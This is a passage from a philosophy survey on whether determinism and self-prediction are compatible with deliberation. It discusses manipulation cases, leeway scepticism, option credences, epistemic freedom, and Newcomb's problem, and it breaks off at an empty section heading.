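Anyone who takes this approach has to say how the neuroscientists' interference differs from ordinary determinism. Cohen considers two proposals. One is that other people's intentions help to cause Betty's choice in every case except the last. The other is that the manipulation is especially invasive only in the first case, or only in the first two. He replies that the source of an influence can't matter by itself, since it would be strange if Betty became able to deliberate on learning that the neuroscientists were philosophical zombies, beings that behave like people but aren't conscious.

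*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* includes an example of Mele's that supports Cohen on this point. Carl has committed to giving up snacks for six months, but he sometimes gives in to an urge to eat one. It's implausible that his responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge arose normally or a manipulator caused it by flashing subliminal "snack" messages at him. But Carl can always resist, and he gives in to only about 5% of the urges the manipulator causes. The article also mentions "bypassing" theories, which explain the effects of manipulation without referring to a manipulator.

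That kind of explanation fits Betty well. The neuroscientists bypass her judgement, and it would be just as useless if a tumour had the same effect on her. An ordinary determinist has no reason to think anything bypasses her own judgement, since she believes the past determines her action *through* it. Cohen says he designed the cases so that there would be no relevant difference in what happens in similar possible situations, which is why he stipulates that the neuroscientists can push Betty in only one direction. But this doesn't give her judgement any influence over which button she presses.

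Cohen could change the first case so that the neuroscientists control Betty's judgement too. She would then believe that a coin has fixed which button she will judge best, and that she will press that button. It's less clear whether she could deliberate. She would still have to go through the reasons to reach a judgement, but she would have little reason to trust it, because the coin landed as it did regardless of which button was better. An ordinary determinist, however, can believe that the merits of the options are among the causes of her judgement, so even this version doesn't show that believing in determinism would stop her from deliberating.

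### Sally and the predictor

Pećnjak and Anić (2026), in *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*, argue, more radically, that if determinism is true, nobody deliberates, whatever anyone believes. In Levy's example, which they discuss, Sally is in a room with two doors, one of them locked. She knows that the unlocked door is the one a perfectly accurate predictor has predicted she will choose. Levy thinks she can deliberate, because which door she goes through depends on how her deliberation turns out. Pećnjak and Anić answer that she doesn't need to, because she can just grab a handle and the door will open.

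That's true if all she wants is to get out. But if one door leads to a garden and the other to a car park, she has good reason to think about which she prefers, since she will get the one she chooses.

Pećnjak and Anić mainly argue that deliberation is something a person actively does, which requires her to control at least a good part of her thinking. In a deterministic world, they say, the past and the laws of nature control a person's thinking, and Sally merely "slips in" to a train of thought. This is close to Steward's argument that nobody acts in a deterministic world, and compatibilists will answer it similarly. Sally controls her thinking if she can direct her attention and correct her mistakes, and earlier causes can determine that she does so. Pećnjak and Anić also think that a determinist could deliberate in a world where determinism is false. She would be wrong about her world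 but would still be deliberating. They leave open whether her beliefs would be consistent.

### Whether a leeway sceptic can decide

Chevarie-Cossette explains in *Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?* that philosophers sometimes understand free will as leeway and sometimes as being the source of one's conduct. Cohen's condition on deliberation is about being the source, whereas Chevarie-Cossette's own objection is about leeway. In *Sceptical Deliberations*, he says that philosophers should ask whether leeway sceptics can deliberate, not whether determinists can, because a determinist can reasonably believe that she has leeway.

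Chevarie-Cossette's requirement that a deliberator must *not* believe one of her options is closed lets people who are undecided about leeway deliberate, but not leeway sceptics. It would explain why Beau, in the Cinema case, can't rationally deliberate about which of two films to see when he knows that one is no longer showing. But so would his belief that deciding on the wrong one wouldn't get him in, and a leeway sceptic needn't believe anything like that about her own options. So Chevarie-Cossette needs a further reason to think that the belief about ability matters, and he finds it in the connection between deliberating and deciding:

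1. If a leeway sceptic can rationally deliberate about whether to do A or B, she can rationally decide to do A or to do B.
2. If she can rationally decide this, she doesn't believe that one of them is something she can't do, unless "can" only means something like "would if she decided to".
3. If that is what "can" means, leeway scepticism is false.
4. So leeway sceptics can't deliberate rationally, unless leeway scepticism is false.

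The first premise relies on the idea that deliberation aims at a decision. Nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to master Russian or Japanese this weekend, because nobody could rationally decide to do either. The third premise is plausible because people often would have acted differently if they had decided to. Chevarie-Cossette would have refrained from writing his paper if he had decided against it, so in this sense of "can" he could have done otherwise.

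Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Chevarie-Cossette points out that it would be odd to say "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot", or to promise help while admitting that one can't give it. Decisions and promises let people plan and coordinate with one another, and an act someone thinks is impossible is no use in a plan. He thinks it is almost as bad to say "I can't do one of these two things, I don't know which, but I shall do the first".

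He grants that the number of options might matter. Someone who knows that one of a hundred options is closed can rationally decide on any of them, but someone who knows that only one is open can't. He thinks having two options, one of them closed, is more like the second situation. If he's wrong, he says, perhaps the sceptic is barred only from deliberating about larger numbers of options. But then it would be strange if Nadia could choose rationally between two flavours of ice cream but not among 32, when she expects to get whichever flavour she chooses.

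### Skye's run

In Chevarie-Cossette's example, Skye is a leeway sceptic deliberating about whether to run or swim. She believes that she can't do one of them, but she doesn't know which. She decides to run, and then predicts that she will run. Since whatever she will do is something she can do, she concludes that she can run.

By the end, her beliefs fit her decision. This makes her more rational than Beau, who learns nothing about which films are showing by deciding on one. But Chevarie-Cossette thinks there is a gap after her decision when, from her point of view, she probably still can't do what she has decided to do. Someone who believed in leeway would have no such gap, because she would have assumed all along that she could run.

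This gap probably doesn't involve any irrationality. If deciding to do something implies believing that one will do it, as Fernandes assumes, Skye predicts that she will run at the moment she decides to. She then only has to infer that she can run, and it isn't irrational to take a second to draw a conclusion. Even if a decision doesn't imply a prediction, Skye knew before she decided that she would very probably do whatever she decided on. So as soon as she realises that she has decided to run, she has good evidence that she can.

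The gap can last much longer when someone doubts that she will carry out her decision. In Chevarie-Cossette's example, a sceptic decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects for a week that she won't go. As a sceptic, she must also suspect that she *can't* go. Mara suspects that she won't keep up her Sunday calls, so she would be in the same position if she were a leeway sceptic. Someone who believes in leeway can say that she is able to ring but might not. Chevarie-Cossette concludes that a sceptic can decide rationally only if she treats her decisions as almost set in stone.

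But Mara suspects only that she won't stick to her plan. If she did, the calls would happen, so it still makes sense for her to plan them and to set a reminder on her phone. Someone who decides to swim while thinking that she can't is in a different position, because if the pool has closed, she won't get a swim however firmly she sticks to her plan. Mara has the same reason to doubt her plan as anyone else who knows that she gives things up. As a sceptic, she describes a future lapse as something she couldn't have avoided, but that doesn't make the lapse any more likely.

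Chevarie-Cossette would reply that this relies on the conditional sense of "can", since it appeals to what would happen if Mara kept to her decision. If that sense is the right one, leeway scepticism is false. A sceptic will say that "can" has two senses. This lets the sceptic keep the conditional sense for deliberating and deny only that anyone has the unconditional ability she thinks responsibility requires. Chevarie-Cossette calls this ad hoc. He thinks deliberating and deciding are the clearest exercises of our freedom, if we have any, so "can" should have the same sense for deliberation and for responsibility.

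That doesn't rule out the sceptic's reply. She could accept that deciding would be the clearest exercise of freedom and still think that a person needs less to plan an afternoon than to deserve punishment. It is also unclear which sense of "can" people have in mind when they deliberate. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (2026), a survey of the experience of deliberating, describes conditional, epistemic and incompatibilist interpretations of the feeling that one could do otherwise. It recommends working out how to study the experience before appealing to it in the free will debate, partly because people's reports may be unreliable.

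### Other ways out for the sceptic

Chevarie-Cossette considers whether a sceptic could deliberate about something else. She might deliberate about what to *try* to do, but she believes she can't try to do otherwise either. She might merely suppose that she has leeway, but suppositions aren't a good basis for action. As Bratman points out, someone who supposes he has a million dollars may conclude he would invest it, but he shouldn't call his broker. Or she might think of making up her mind as discovering what she already intends, but sometimes she has no intention to discover and has to form one.

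People also sometimes seem to decide, quite reasonably, to do something they believe is impossible. A lifeguard tries to save a swimmer he thinks is dead. A prisoner decides to resist torture although he is convinced that he can't. Chevarie-Cossette suggests that the prisoner has really decided to resist for as long as possible, but admits that this kind of answer doesn't fit the lifeguard so easily. He also suggests that it may be irrational to believe that an option is impossible when the stakes are very high, or that making such a decision may be useful even though it is irrational. None of these answers would help a sceptic in ordinary life, where the stakes are usually low.

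He has some sympathy for leeway scepticism and says his account of deliberation is probably more convincing than his argument against sceptics.

### A dilemma about "can"

Chevarie-Cossette (2023), in *Deliberation and the possibility of skepticism*, turns the argument into a dilemma. The sceptic says that a deliberator only has to presume that she would do whatever she decided on. Chevarie-Cossette replies that this requirement rules out some good deliberation. A forgetful man can deliberate about whether to ring his mother tomorrow, even if he can't presume that he would remember to try. The requirement also fails to rule out some bad deliberation. Someone with a phobia of red sugar balls might presume that she would eat one if she decided to, while knowing that she can't decide to.

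Similar cases count against defining "can" as "would if one decided to". So he thinks the sceptic faces a dilemma. If she can repair her condition on deliberation, the same repair will fix the conditional definition of ability, and then people often can do otherwise. If she can't, she has to accept that deliberators must presume their own options are open, which leeway sceptics deny.

The case of the sugar balls depends on how one states the condition. Chevarie-Cossette's condition concerns what the person would do if she *decided* to eat one, while Pereboom's concerns what she would do if she *judged* it best. Someone with a severe phobia presumably wouldn't eat a sugar ball even if she judged it best, so she fails Pereboom's condition. Chevarie-Cossette objects to conditions like Pereboom's because people often decide without finding a decisive reason. That is a real problem, but a sceptic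 could add a clause to cover ties without claiming to have defined ability.

The chapter also weakens his earlier conclusion. He now accepts that leeway sceptics can deliberate rationally if they give up their scepticism while deliberating, even if giving it up is itself irrational. But he thinks they can't deliberate rationally while remaining sceptics. That would be a serious problem for someone like Pereboom, who wants people to live by his view and to abandon blame and retributive punishment, but much less of a problem for a sceptic who claims only that her view is true.

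## Whether a deliberator can predict her own choice

Under Pereboom's condition of epistemic openness, a deliberator can't be certain what she will do, but she can think one option more likely than another. At half past nine, Mara might think there is a 70% chance that she'll take the hospital job. Some decision theorists say she can't rationally think even this while she is still making up her mind.

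Her 70% would be an option credence, the probability a deliberating agent gives to taking a particular option. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that models of decision-making should leave option credences out, and Isaac Levi later defended a similar view with the slogan that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek quotes Spohn's remark that probably anyone will find it absurd to assume that people have subjective probabilities for things under their own control, and replies that he does not find it absurd.

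### Having no credence and not being certain

The claim has a weak version and a strong one. On the weak version, Mara can't be certain that she will take a particular job, or that she won't. On the strong version, she can't have any probability for taking either job, whether 0.7, 0.5 or 0.01. Someone who is 99.9% sure what she'll choose violates only the strong version.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) accepts both versions. Under his weak version, Mara can be certain that she'll take one of the two jobs, as long as she isn't certain which. Levi also distinguishes certainty from probability 1. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the share of heads would settle at a half with probability 1, but it's still possible that it wouldn't. So his weak version requires only that each option be a "serious possibility" for the deliberator, meaning compatible with everything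 she fully believes.

Neither version applies to other people, or to the deliberator herself at other times. Mara's sister can be 95% confident that Mara will take the hospital job, and Mara could have had a credence about it last week, before she started deliberating.

### Betting on a glass of red

The strong version is surprising, because Mara is uncertain what she'll do and probability is the usual way to represent uncertainty. The best-known argument for the strong version relies on the idea that bets reveal credences. If someone would pay at most 70p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 0.7, and many decision theorists identify this rate with her credence.

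Suppose Mara goes out to dinner and can have a free glass of white or red wine. The white is worth £5 to her and the red £4, so without any bets she would take the white. Now a friend offers to sell her a bet that pays £10 if she takes the red. The table shows how she would fare with each wine, with and without the bet, at two prices for the bet.

| What Mara does | If the bet costs £8 | If the bet costs £9.50 |
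|---|---|---|
| Takes white without the bet | £5 | £5 |
| Takes red without the bet | £4 | £4 |
| Buys the bet and takes red | £4 + £10 − £8 = £6 | £4 + £10 − £9.50 = £4.50 |
| Buys the bet and takes white | £5 − £8 = −£3 | £5 − £9.50 = −£4.50 |

At £8 she should buy the bet and drink the red, and at £9.50 she should refuse it and drink the white. She stops gaining at £9, so her betting rate for taking red is 0.9. This rate doesn't show that she was 90% confident of taking red, because she was going to take white until her friend offered the bet. It reflects the size of the prize and the £1 difference between the wines.

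If the prize for taking red is £2, she should pay up to £1 for the bet, so her betting rate is 0.5. If the prize is £100, she should pay up to £99, so the rate is 0.99. A bet that pays £10 if she takes white is worth buying at any price below £10, so her betting rate for white is 1. When the prize for red is also £10, her rates for the two wines add up to 1.9, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1.

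Rabinowicz (2002) explains in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* that someone's willingness to bet that she will choose an option depends on the net gain from the bet and how much she values the option, not on the odds. Mara should pay £8.50 for a bet that returns £10 if she takes red, because the £1.50 she gains makes up for drinking the worse wine. She should refuse to pay 60p for one that returns £1.50, even though its odds are far better, because a gain of 90p doesn't make up for the worse wine.

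Spohn concludes that betting rates make no sense for a person's own options, so she has no credences about them either. In a slightly different argument, Levi considers a bet on the option the person prefers and finds that she should pay anything up to the full prize for the bet, which gives a betting rate of 1. If betting rates are credences, she is then certain that she will choose that option.

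### What the bets measure

Hájek accepts the calculations but thinks they show only that betting rates aren't always credences. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake until five in the morning. The bet would change how likely he was to sleep, but he had a credence about it before the bet was offered. Similarly, a cold thermometer cools a thimble of hot tea, but the tea had a temperature before anyone measured it.

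Fernandes agrees that the argument shows only that the usual way of measuring credences doesn't work here, and she cites further arguments by James Joyce and Rabinowicz. Some signs of option credences also don't involve bets. While still choosing his wine, Hájek can judge that he is more likely to have red than to have red followed by port, and more likely to have both than to drink a shot of petrol. If someone can make comparisons like these, it's hard to see why she couldn't sometimes assign numerical probabilities to her options.

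Rabinowicz also objects to Levi's calculation. In a passage Levi quotes, Rabinowicz says that someone with any doubt that she will take an option may be wary of paying for a bet on it. If Mara pays £8 but then takes the white, she ends up £3 down. So the price she is willing to pay might reflect her confidence after all.

Levi answers that Mara is choosing between whole packages, such as buying the bet and taking red. A package is an option for her only if she is sure she would carry it out once she chose it. If a waiter were going to decide which wine she drank, her bets would reveal what she expected, but then she wouldn't be deliberating about the wine. Levi's answer is good if she orders the wine and buys the bet together. It's less convincing if she has to buy the bet an hour before dinner, since she may reasonably wonder whether she'll stick to her plan.

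### Useless but not incoherent

Levi's reply to Rabinowicz also shows that he claims less than people often suppose. He doesn't think option credences are incoherent in themselves. His argument assumes that credences match betting rates and help determine how much each option is worth. He calls option credences that don't do this a "useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

If they do match her betting rates, Levi thinks they make the rules of rational choice pointless:

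1. Mara's betting rates imply that she is certain she'll choose one of the options that are best by her own standards.
2. So no other option is a serious possibility for her.
3. By the weak version of his thesis, she can deliberate only among serious possibilities.
4. So all the options she is deliberating about are already among the best, and a rule that tells her to choose one of the best rules nothing out.

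Hájek disputes several steps of this argument. A rational person doesn't have to be certain that she will choose rationally, since she may have evidence that she sometimes doesn't. And even if Mara were certain that she'd choose the better job, she might not know which job that was. Until she works it out, both jobs are serious possibilities for her. Levi could say that he means an ideally rational agent, who sees at once which option is best, but Hájek replies that such an agent wouldn't need to deliberate.

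The point about not knowing which job is better seems decisive for people like Mara, because she spends most of the hour between nine and ten trying to find out. That leaves Levi with only the claim that option credences are useless in deliberation, which is much easier to defend.

Although Joyce thinks deliberators can have option credences, he agrees with part of this claim. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) quotes him as saying that it is always fallacious to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. If Mara's only argument for the hospital is that she'll probably end up there, she hasn't found anything good about the job.

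But option credences can be useful for other purposes. Fernandes points out that they help people make further plans before they have finished deliberating. If Mara thinks she'll probably take the hospital job, she might ask a friend there about flats. Her credence can also change while she deliberates. In one of Hájek's examples, someone is choosing between two universities when the dean of one raises its offer by $10,000. It is natural for him to think he is now more likely to go there, even though he hasn't finished deliberating.

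Hájek adds that a ban on option credences would also rule out some credences about other things. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. His credence that she will worry must then equal his credence that he will go to Iraq. So under the ban, he could have no credence about whether she will worry while he deliberates.

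Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation gives option credences a much bigger role. An agent starts with a probability for each option and uses these probabilities to calculate what each option is worth. She then raises her probability for the options that are worth more than her present state of indecision. She repeats this, and at the moment of decision her probability for one option is virtually 1. Game theorists also use players' probabilities for their own moves, for example in some accounts of how players coordinate by responding to a signal.

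These theories won't persuade Levi, because he thinks his thesis counts against any theory that needs option credences. The examples of plans and worried spouses are harder for him to dismiss, since people do form expectations about their own choices while they are still deciding.

### When an option has probability zero

There is a separate mathematical reason to think that a deliberator can't be certain what she'll do. In evidential decision theory, as Richard Jeffrey developed it, the value of an option is an average of how well it could turn out. Each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability given that the agent takes the option. To find the probability of a state *S* given an option *A*, we divide the probability of both by the probability of the option:

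P(*S* | *A*) = P(*S* and *A*) / P(*A*)

Suppose the school job is worth 10 to Mara if the head teacher stays and 2 if the head teacher leaves. She gives a probability of 0.15 to taking the job and the head staying, and 0.15 to taking it and the head leaving, so her probability of taking the job is 0.3. If she takes it, the probability that the head stays is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5, and the probability that the head leaves is also 0.5. So the job is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

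Now suppose Mara becomes almost sure she won't take the job at the school, and all three probabilities fall to a tenth of what they were. Dividing 0.015 by 0.03 still gives 0.5, so the job is still worth 6 despite her doubt that she'll take it. This is what Joyce means when he says that the probabilities of acts "wash out" of the calculation.

But if she is certain that she won't take the school job, and so gives taking it probability zero, calculating its value means dividing zero by zero. The result is undefined, so the theory assigns the job no value, not even zero, and she can't compare it with the hospital job.

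This supports the weak version of the thesis, but it's no objection to a credence of 0.7, or even 0.999. It also depends on the formula that defines conditional probabilities by division, and Hájek would rather treat them as basic. That seems sensible, because someone who is certain that she won't drink petrol can still know that it would make her ill. Levi prefers theories that use the probabilities of outcomes given each option but assign no probabilities to the options themselves, so he never has to divide by an option's probability.

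Replacing the formula shows only that Mara could be certain of her choice and still say what the other job was worth. It doesn't show that she'd have any reason to work that out, or that she could sensibly deliberate while certain.

### The part that Liu and Price keep

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) think that much of this disagreement is about words. Hájek calls the strong version the DARC thesis, short for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". One of his objections is that, on this thesis, a person's credence about her choice would vanish when she started to deliberate and reappear when she finished. Bayesians, who model beliefs as probabilities, normally think that credences should change only in response to evidence.

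Liu and Price reply that gaps like this are common. They imagine that Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. Over lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. A constable who reported that she is 75% confident would mislead people. Her old credence may still be stored in her memory, but it's out of date and she doesn't yet have a new one. Whether to call the stored figure a "credence" is partly a choice about terminology.

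However, this would be equally true of anyone who takes time to think, so it doesn't explain what is special about deliberating over one's own actions. To explain this, Liu and Price turn to the philosopher Richard Moran. He observes that someone who asks herself whether she believes it's raining normally answers by considering whether it is raining, not by studying herself. Moran calls this transparency. Similarly, when Mara asks herself what she is going to do, she normally answers by considering what to do.

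Liu and Price give the example of a guesthouse owner who asks a guest each morning whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The first question asks for a decision and the second for a prediction. One morning the owner sarcastically changes the second question to whether the guest expects to order toast today. It now seems to repeat the first, because the guest would normally answer it by deciding.

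Liu and Price therefore keep a weaker version of the thesis, that someone deliberating about what to do can't, as part of that deliberation, treat it as a theoretical question to answer from evidence about herself. This allows several things that the strong version seemed to forbid. She can keep a record of an earlier credence, she can have a credence that comes from tentative deliberation, and a phone in her pocket can predict her choice while she makes it. Liu and Price think Levi and Joyce both accept this version and disagree mainly about what to call "deliberation".

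It also helps with another of Hájek's puzzles. He finds it odd that onlookers may have a credence about Mara's choice but she may not, when she has better evidence than they do, including any slight inclination she notices in herself. Liu and Price answer that she can find out by deciding, which onlookers can't do, and that deciding interferes with the onlookers' way of finding out.

But this doesn't show that Mara can't have a credence of 0.7. She could stop at half past nine, reflect that she has taken the steadier option for thirty years, and conclude that she'll probably take the hospital job. Then she could go back to comparing commutes. While reflecting, she would be thinking about herself as her sister might, but she could still remember her conclusion afterward.

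### Predicting that one will give up

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks Hájek makes his case too easy by discussing wine and dinner. She says he misses the most plausible version of the thesis, Berislav Marušić's, which is about decisions that are hard to carry out.

In one of his cases, someone is considering running a marathon, which would take months of training. She has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will keep this one, she is going against her evidence. If she believes she probably won't, it's hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. Yet people would lose a great deal if they never made resolutions like this. Vavova thinks the problem is urgent for students from groups with poor odds of success, such as women in philosophy, who by one estimate hold only 16.6% of full-time jobs in the field.

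She compares this with a runner who would certainly do the training but has to win a place in a lottery, which she has a 30% chance of doing. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners. But the first runner would be wrong to think of her own laziness as she would think of the lottery, because whether she trains is up to her. If she treats giving up as something that may just happen to her, she makes it more likely.

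Vavova concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction but doesn't abolish it. She insists that the 30% is still relevant. A smoker who ignores how many people fail to quit may try to quit without any support, at the worst possible time. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also defends using this kind of self-prediction, arguing that the objections don't justify a blanket ban. But the paper holds that the standards a fully rational and strong-willed person would follow still carry some weight for people who expect to fall short of them.

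Vavova is less sure how to represent the difference between the two runners. Perhaps the first runner should be more confident than her record suggests, because the outcome is up to her, or perhaps her record is just weaker evidence than the lottery odds. The first suggestion seems too generous, because her past resolutions were also up to her, and she broke most of them.

These cases also raise a different question from Spohn and Levi's, which is whether someone can have a credence about which option she will choose. The runner's 30% is about whether she'll do what she has already chosen, as are Mara's doubts about ringing every Sunday. Levi sets such cases aside because his argument assumes that an agent is sure she would carry out whatever she chose. Vavova may be right that they matter more in life than cases like the glass of wine, but they don't show that Mara lacks a credence about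 which job she'll pick.

### Decisions as beliefs

Some philosophers think a person can deliberate even if she has conclusive evidence about what she'll choose, because she doesn't have to believe what the evidence indicates. David Velleman calls this freedom "epistemic freedom". Someone has it when she could believe any of several incompatible things and be right whichever she believed.

In Velleman's example, a doctor says where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse takes the patient wherever the doctor says. Suppose all the evidence, including evidence about the doctor, proves that the patient is going to the X-ray room. The doctor would still have been right if he had said "the ward", because the nurse would then have taken the patient there. So he is free to contradict what the evidence proves.

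Velleman thinks people have a standing desire to know what they are doing as they begin to do it, so they are inclined to do what they expect to do. Fernandes explains Velleman's theory of decision with Tamsin, who is torn between going to bed and staying up to read. If Tamsin comes to believe that she'll stay up, the extra motive to do what she expects may be enough to keep her up. Her belief then makes itself true, and if she knows that it does, the belief can be her decision.

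On Joyce and Ismael's variant, Tamsin's belief that she decides to go to bed constitutes her decision rather than causing it, much as saying "I promise" constitutes a promise. Joyce (2007) concludes in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that deliberating agents are "free to believe what they want about their own actions".

If these philosophers are right, even the weak version of Levi's thesis is false. Mara could be certain that she'll take the hospital job and still deliberate, because she would know that if she came to believe she'd take the school job instead, that belief would be true.

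One might object that a person can believe she will do something without deciding to do it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer who has let neuroscientists put a chip in her brain for an experiment. They tell her they'll send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she predicts that she will go. The paper uses this case to show that predicting differs from deciding, and holds that a decision gives a person a view of her future based on reasons rather than evidence. Velleman can accept that the volunteer hasn't decided, because the chip will make her walk whether or not she expects to, and so her belief doesn't make itself true.

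### Fernandes's objections

Fernandes has two objections that are harder to answer. The first is that ordinary beliefs based on evidence can also make themselves true. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her that she'll go to bed, and she believes him. Because she tends to do what she expects, her belief gets her to bed, when otherwise she would have stayed up. Perhaps she would also have taken a bath if he had said she would. Then she has epistemic freedom over beliefs she would form just by trusting her partner. So epistemic freedom can't explain why people feel free specifically when they decide.

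Her second objection is that even if a belief would be justified once someone held it, that doesn't justify forming it. Tamsin's son Carlo is wondering what Santa will bring him. His mother finds out what he comes to believe he'll get and, within reason, buys it. He knows from past years that these beliefs come true. But that doesn't entitle him to conclude now that he is getting a toy bear, since he has no more reason to expect a bear than a train. He still wouldn't be entitled to conclude it if he found out that his mother buys whatever he expects, within reason.

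Carlo's case suggests why the doctor seemed so free. When a doctor announces where the nurse will take a patient, he is giving an instruction, and he doesn't need evidence for that. If decisions don't need evidence either, that's a reason not to identify them with beliefs.

Fernandes thinks the underlying problem is that these theories assume people seem able to believe things at will. Her example is Raamy, who is so stubborn that if he believed he would swim in a certain river, he'd do it. But the river is full of crocodiles, and he is so afraid of them that he can't form the belief. He doesn't feel free to swim there, although the belief would make itself true. To exclude Raamy, Velleman would have to add that a person must seem able to form the belief. But if we grant that Tamsin seems able to form whichever belief she likes about what she'll do, we have already granted that she seems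 able to decide, and the point about justification explains nothing further.

Fernandes therefore prefers accounts based on ignorance, like Kapitan's and Levi's. On these accounts, Tamsin seems free partly because her beliefs leave open what she will decide. Fernandes doesn't accept Levi's ban on option credences and requires only that each option be a serious possibility. In *A Deliberative Account of Causation* (2016), Fernandes adds that the decision has to settle what the agent will do, as far as her beliefs are concerned.

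The chess novice, who knows that he will castle but hasn't yet decided to, is a difficult case for ignorance accounts. Fernandes would have to say that the novice isn't deliberating about whether to castle. That may be right, since he seems to be working out why the move is good. But it's less clear what he is doing when he decides.

### When the prediction comes from someone else

Even if Mara's own predictions don't interfere with her choice, someone else's might. Askell asks whether free choice limits what other people can predict, even if they know everything about the agent and her situation and she doesn't choose at random.

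In her example, a machine predicts what people will do with 99% accuracy, as long as they don't see its predictions. When it shows Bob, a rebel, how likely he is to do something, he does it if the figure is below 50% and doesn't otherwise. So any figure it shows him will be misleading. If it shows a 90% chance that he'll raise his hand, for example, he keeps it down.

No method can always correctly predict what a person will do if he sees each prediction and always does the opposite. Askell compares this to the halting problem in computer science, where a similar argument shows that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

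The problem arises even if Bob has no metaphysically open alternatives. He follows a fixed rule, so earlier events could determine everything he does. A second machine, given the first one's announcement, could predict his response perfectly as long as it didn't announce its own prediction. Askell herself doubts that the result should worry anyone much, because it concerns predictions that affect what they predict.

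Bob's case casts doubt on Joyce's claim that it's always fallacious to treat the likelihood of an act as a reason for or against it. If Bob enjoys defying predictions, the fact that someone has predicted an act gives him a reason not to do it. Askell thinks Bob's predictions about himself could also give him such a reason, although he would then either predict wrongly or fail to do what he wants.

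She also suggests a way Bob might be unable to defy himself. Perhaps he can't help forming an accurate prediction after he forms an intention but before he acts on it. But by then he has made up his mind, so he isn't predicting a choice he still has to make.

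## Calculating the value of an option that may be ruled out in advance

Mara valued the school job at 6 by averaging over the ways it might turn out. But if determinism is true and she is going to take the hospital job, no outcome of taking the school job is consistent with the past and the laws of nature. The philosopher Toby Solomon argues that if she merely suspects her choice is predetermined, one leading theory of rational choice may be unable to put a value on either job. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed describes a bet on which he thinks the same theory gives plainly wrong advice.

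### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists call an average like Mara's the option's expected utility, and they recommend the option with the highest one. The average depends on how probable each outcome is if the agent takes the option, and "if" can mean two things here. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, gives the example of a watch. Having a Rolex rather than a Timex is good evidence that a person is rich, because most people who buy Rolexes are rich, but buying one makes a person poorer. Evidential decision theory, which produced Mara's figure of 6, treats taking an option as evidence, while causal decision theory considers only what the option would bring about. If a choice has no influence on some fact, a causal decision theorist gives that fact the same probability whichever option she is considering.

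The two theories usually favour the same option, but they disagree about Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by Robert Nozick in 1969. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, and left it empty if he expected her to two-box.

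| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Kment works through both calculations in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. On the evidential theory, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, because it is excellent evidence that the million is there. Two-boxing is worth only 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

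On the causal theory, the player can't influence what the predictor did yesterday, so the probability *p* that the million is in the opaque box is the same for both options. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Kment adds an argument that many people find compelling. If the player could see into the opaque box, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. Since she knows what she would do with more information, she should do it now. Evidential decision theorists can answer that one-boxers tend to get the million.

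Nothing in the story implies that the player's choice is predetermined. The predictor may just be a good judge of character, like Mara's sister.

### Combinations that can't happen

Suppose, though, that the player thinks her choice may be predetermined. Solomon's problem then arises as follows:

1. She gives some probability, say 10%, to the possibility that the past and the laws have fixed that she will take both boxes.
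2. It's contradictory to suppose that she one-boxes when they have fixed this. There is no such outcome, so it has no value, not even a low one.
3. Her choice has no influence on what the past and the laws have fixed. So, by the reasoning that favoured two-boxing, this possibility keeps its probability of 10% when she considers one-boxing.
4. The expected utility of one-boxing therefore includes 10% of a value that doesn't exist, which makes the whole sum undefined.

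If she also gives some probability to being predetermined to one-box, the value of two-boxing is undefined too, and she can't compare the options.

An option with probability zero also has an undefined value on some theories, but the difficulty here is different, since it can arise even when the player thinks she is equally likely to take either option. Evidential decision theory avoids it. The impossible combination is one-boxing after being predetermined to take both boxes, and it drops out of the sum because its probability is zero given that she one-boxes.

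The problem comes from predetermination, not merely from truths about the future. Suppose it is true that the player will take both boxes, but nothing in the past has fixed this. One-boxing is also inconsistent with that truth. But whether the player will take both boxes depends on what she does, so a causal decision theorist can give that claim probability zero when evaluating one-boxing. Treating the player's real options as decisions rather than actions doesn't solve the problem, because the past may have fixed her decision too.

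Solomon describes three ways to avoid the problem, each with a cost:

- The player could assume, while she decides, that her choice isn't predetermined. But she would then be ignoring a possibility that her evidence supports.
- She could give the impossible combinations a probability of zero and share out their probability among the others. But then the probability of something she can't influence may depend on which option she is considering, and the argument for two-boxing relied on its staying the same. On many ways of sharing it out, she should one-box if she is confident enough that her choice is predetermined.
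- She could give the impossible combinations a value by asking what *would* happen if she one-boxed anyway, contrary to what the past and the laws had fixed. But then outcomes that she knows can't happen would affect her choice, which leads to bad advice in cases like Ahmed's.

Solomon offers this as a challenge to causal decision theorists, not as a refutation. It makes precise a worry that the literature on deliberation tends to leave vague. Van Inwagen thought that a determinist contradicts herself by deliberating. Solomon locates the contradiction in particular entries of her calculation and asks what numbers she intends to enter.

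### Betting on the past

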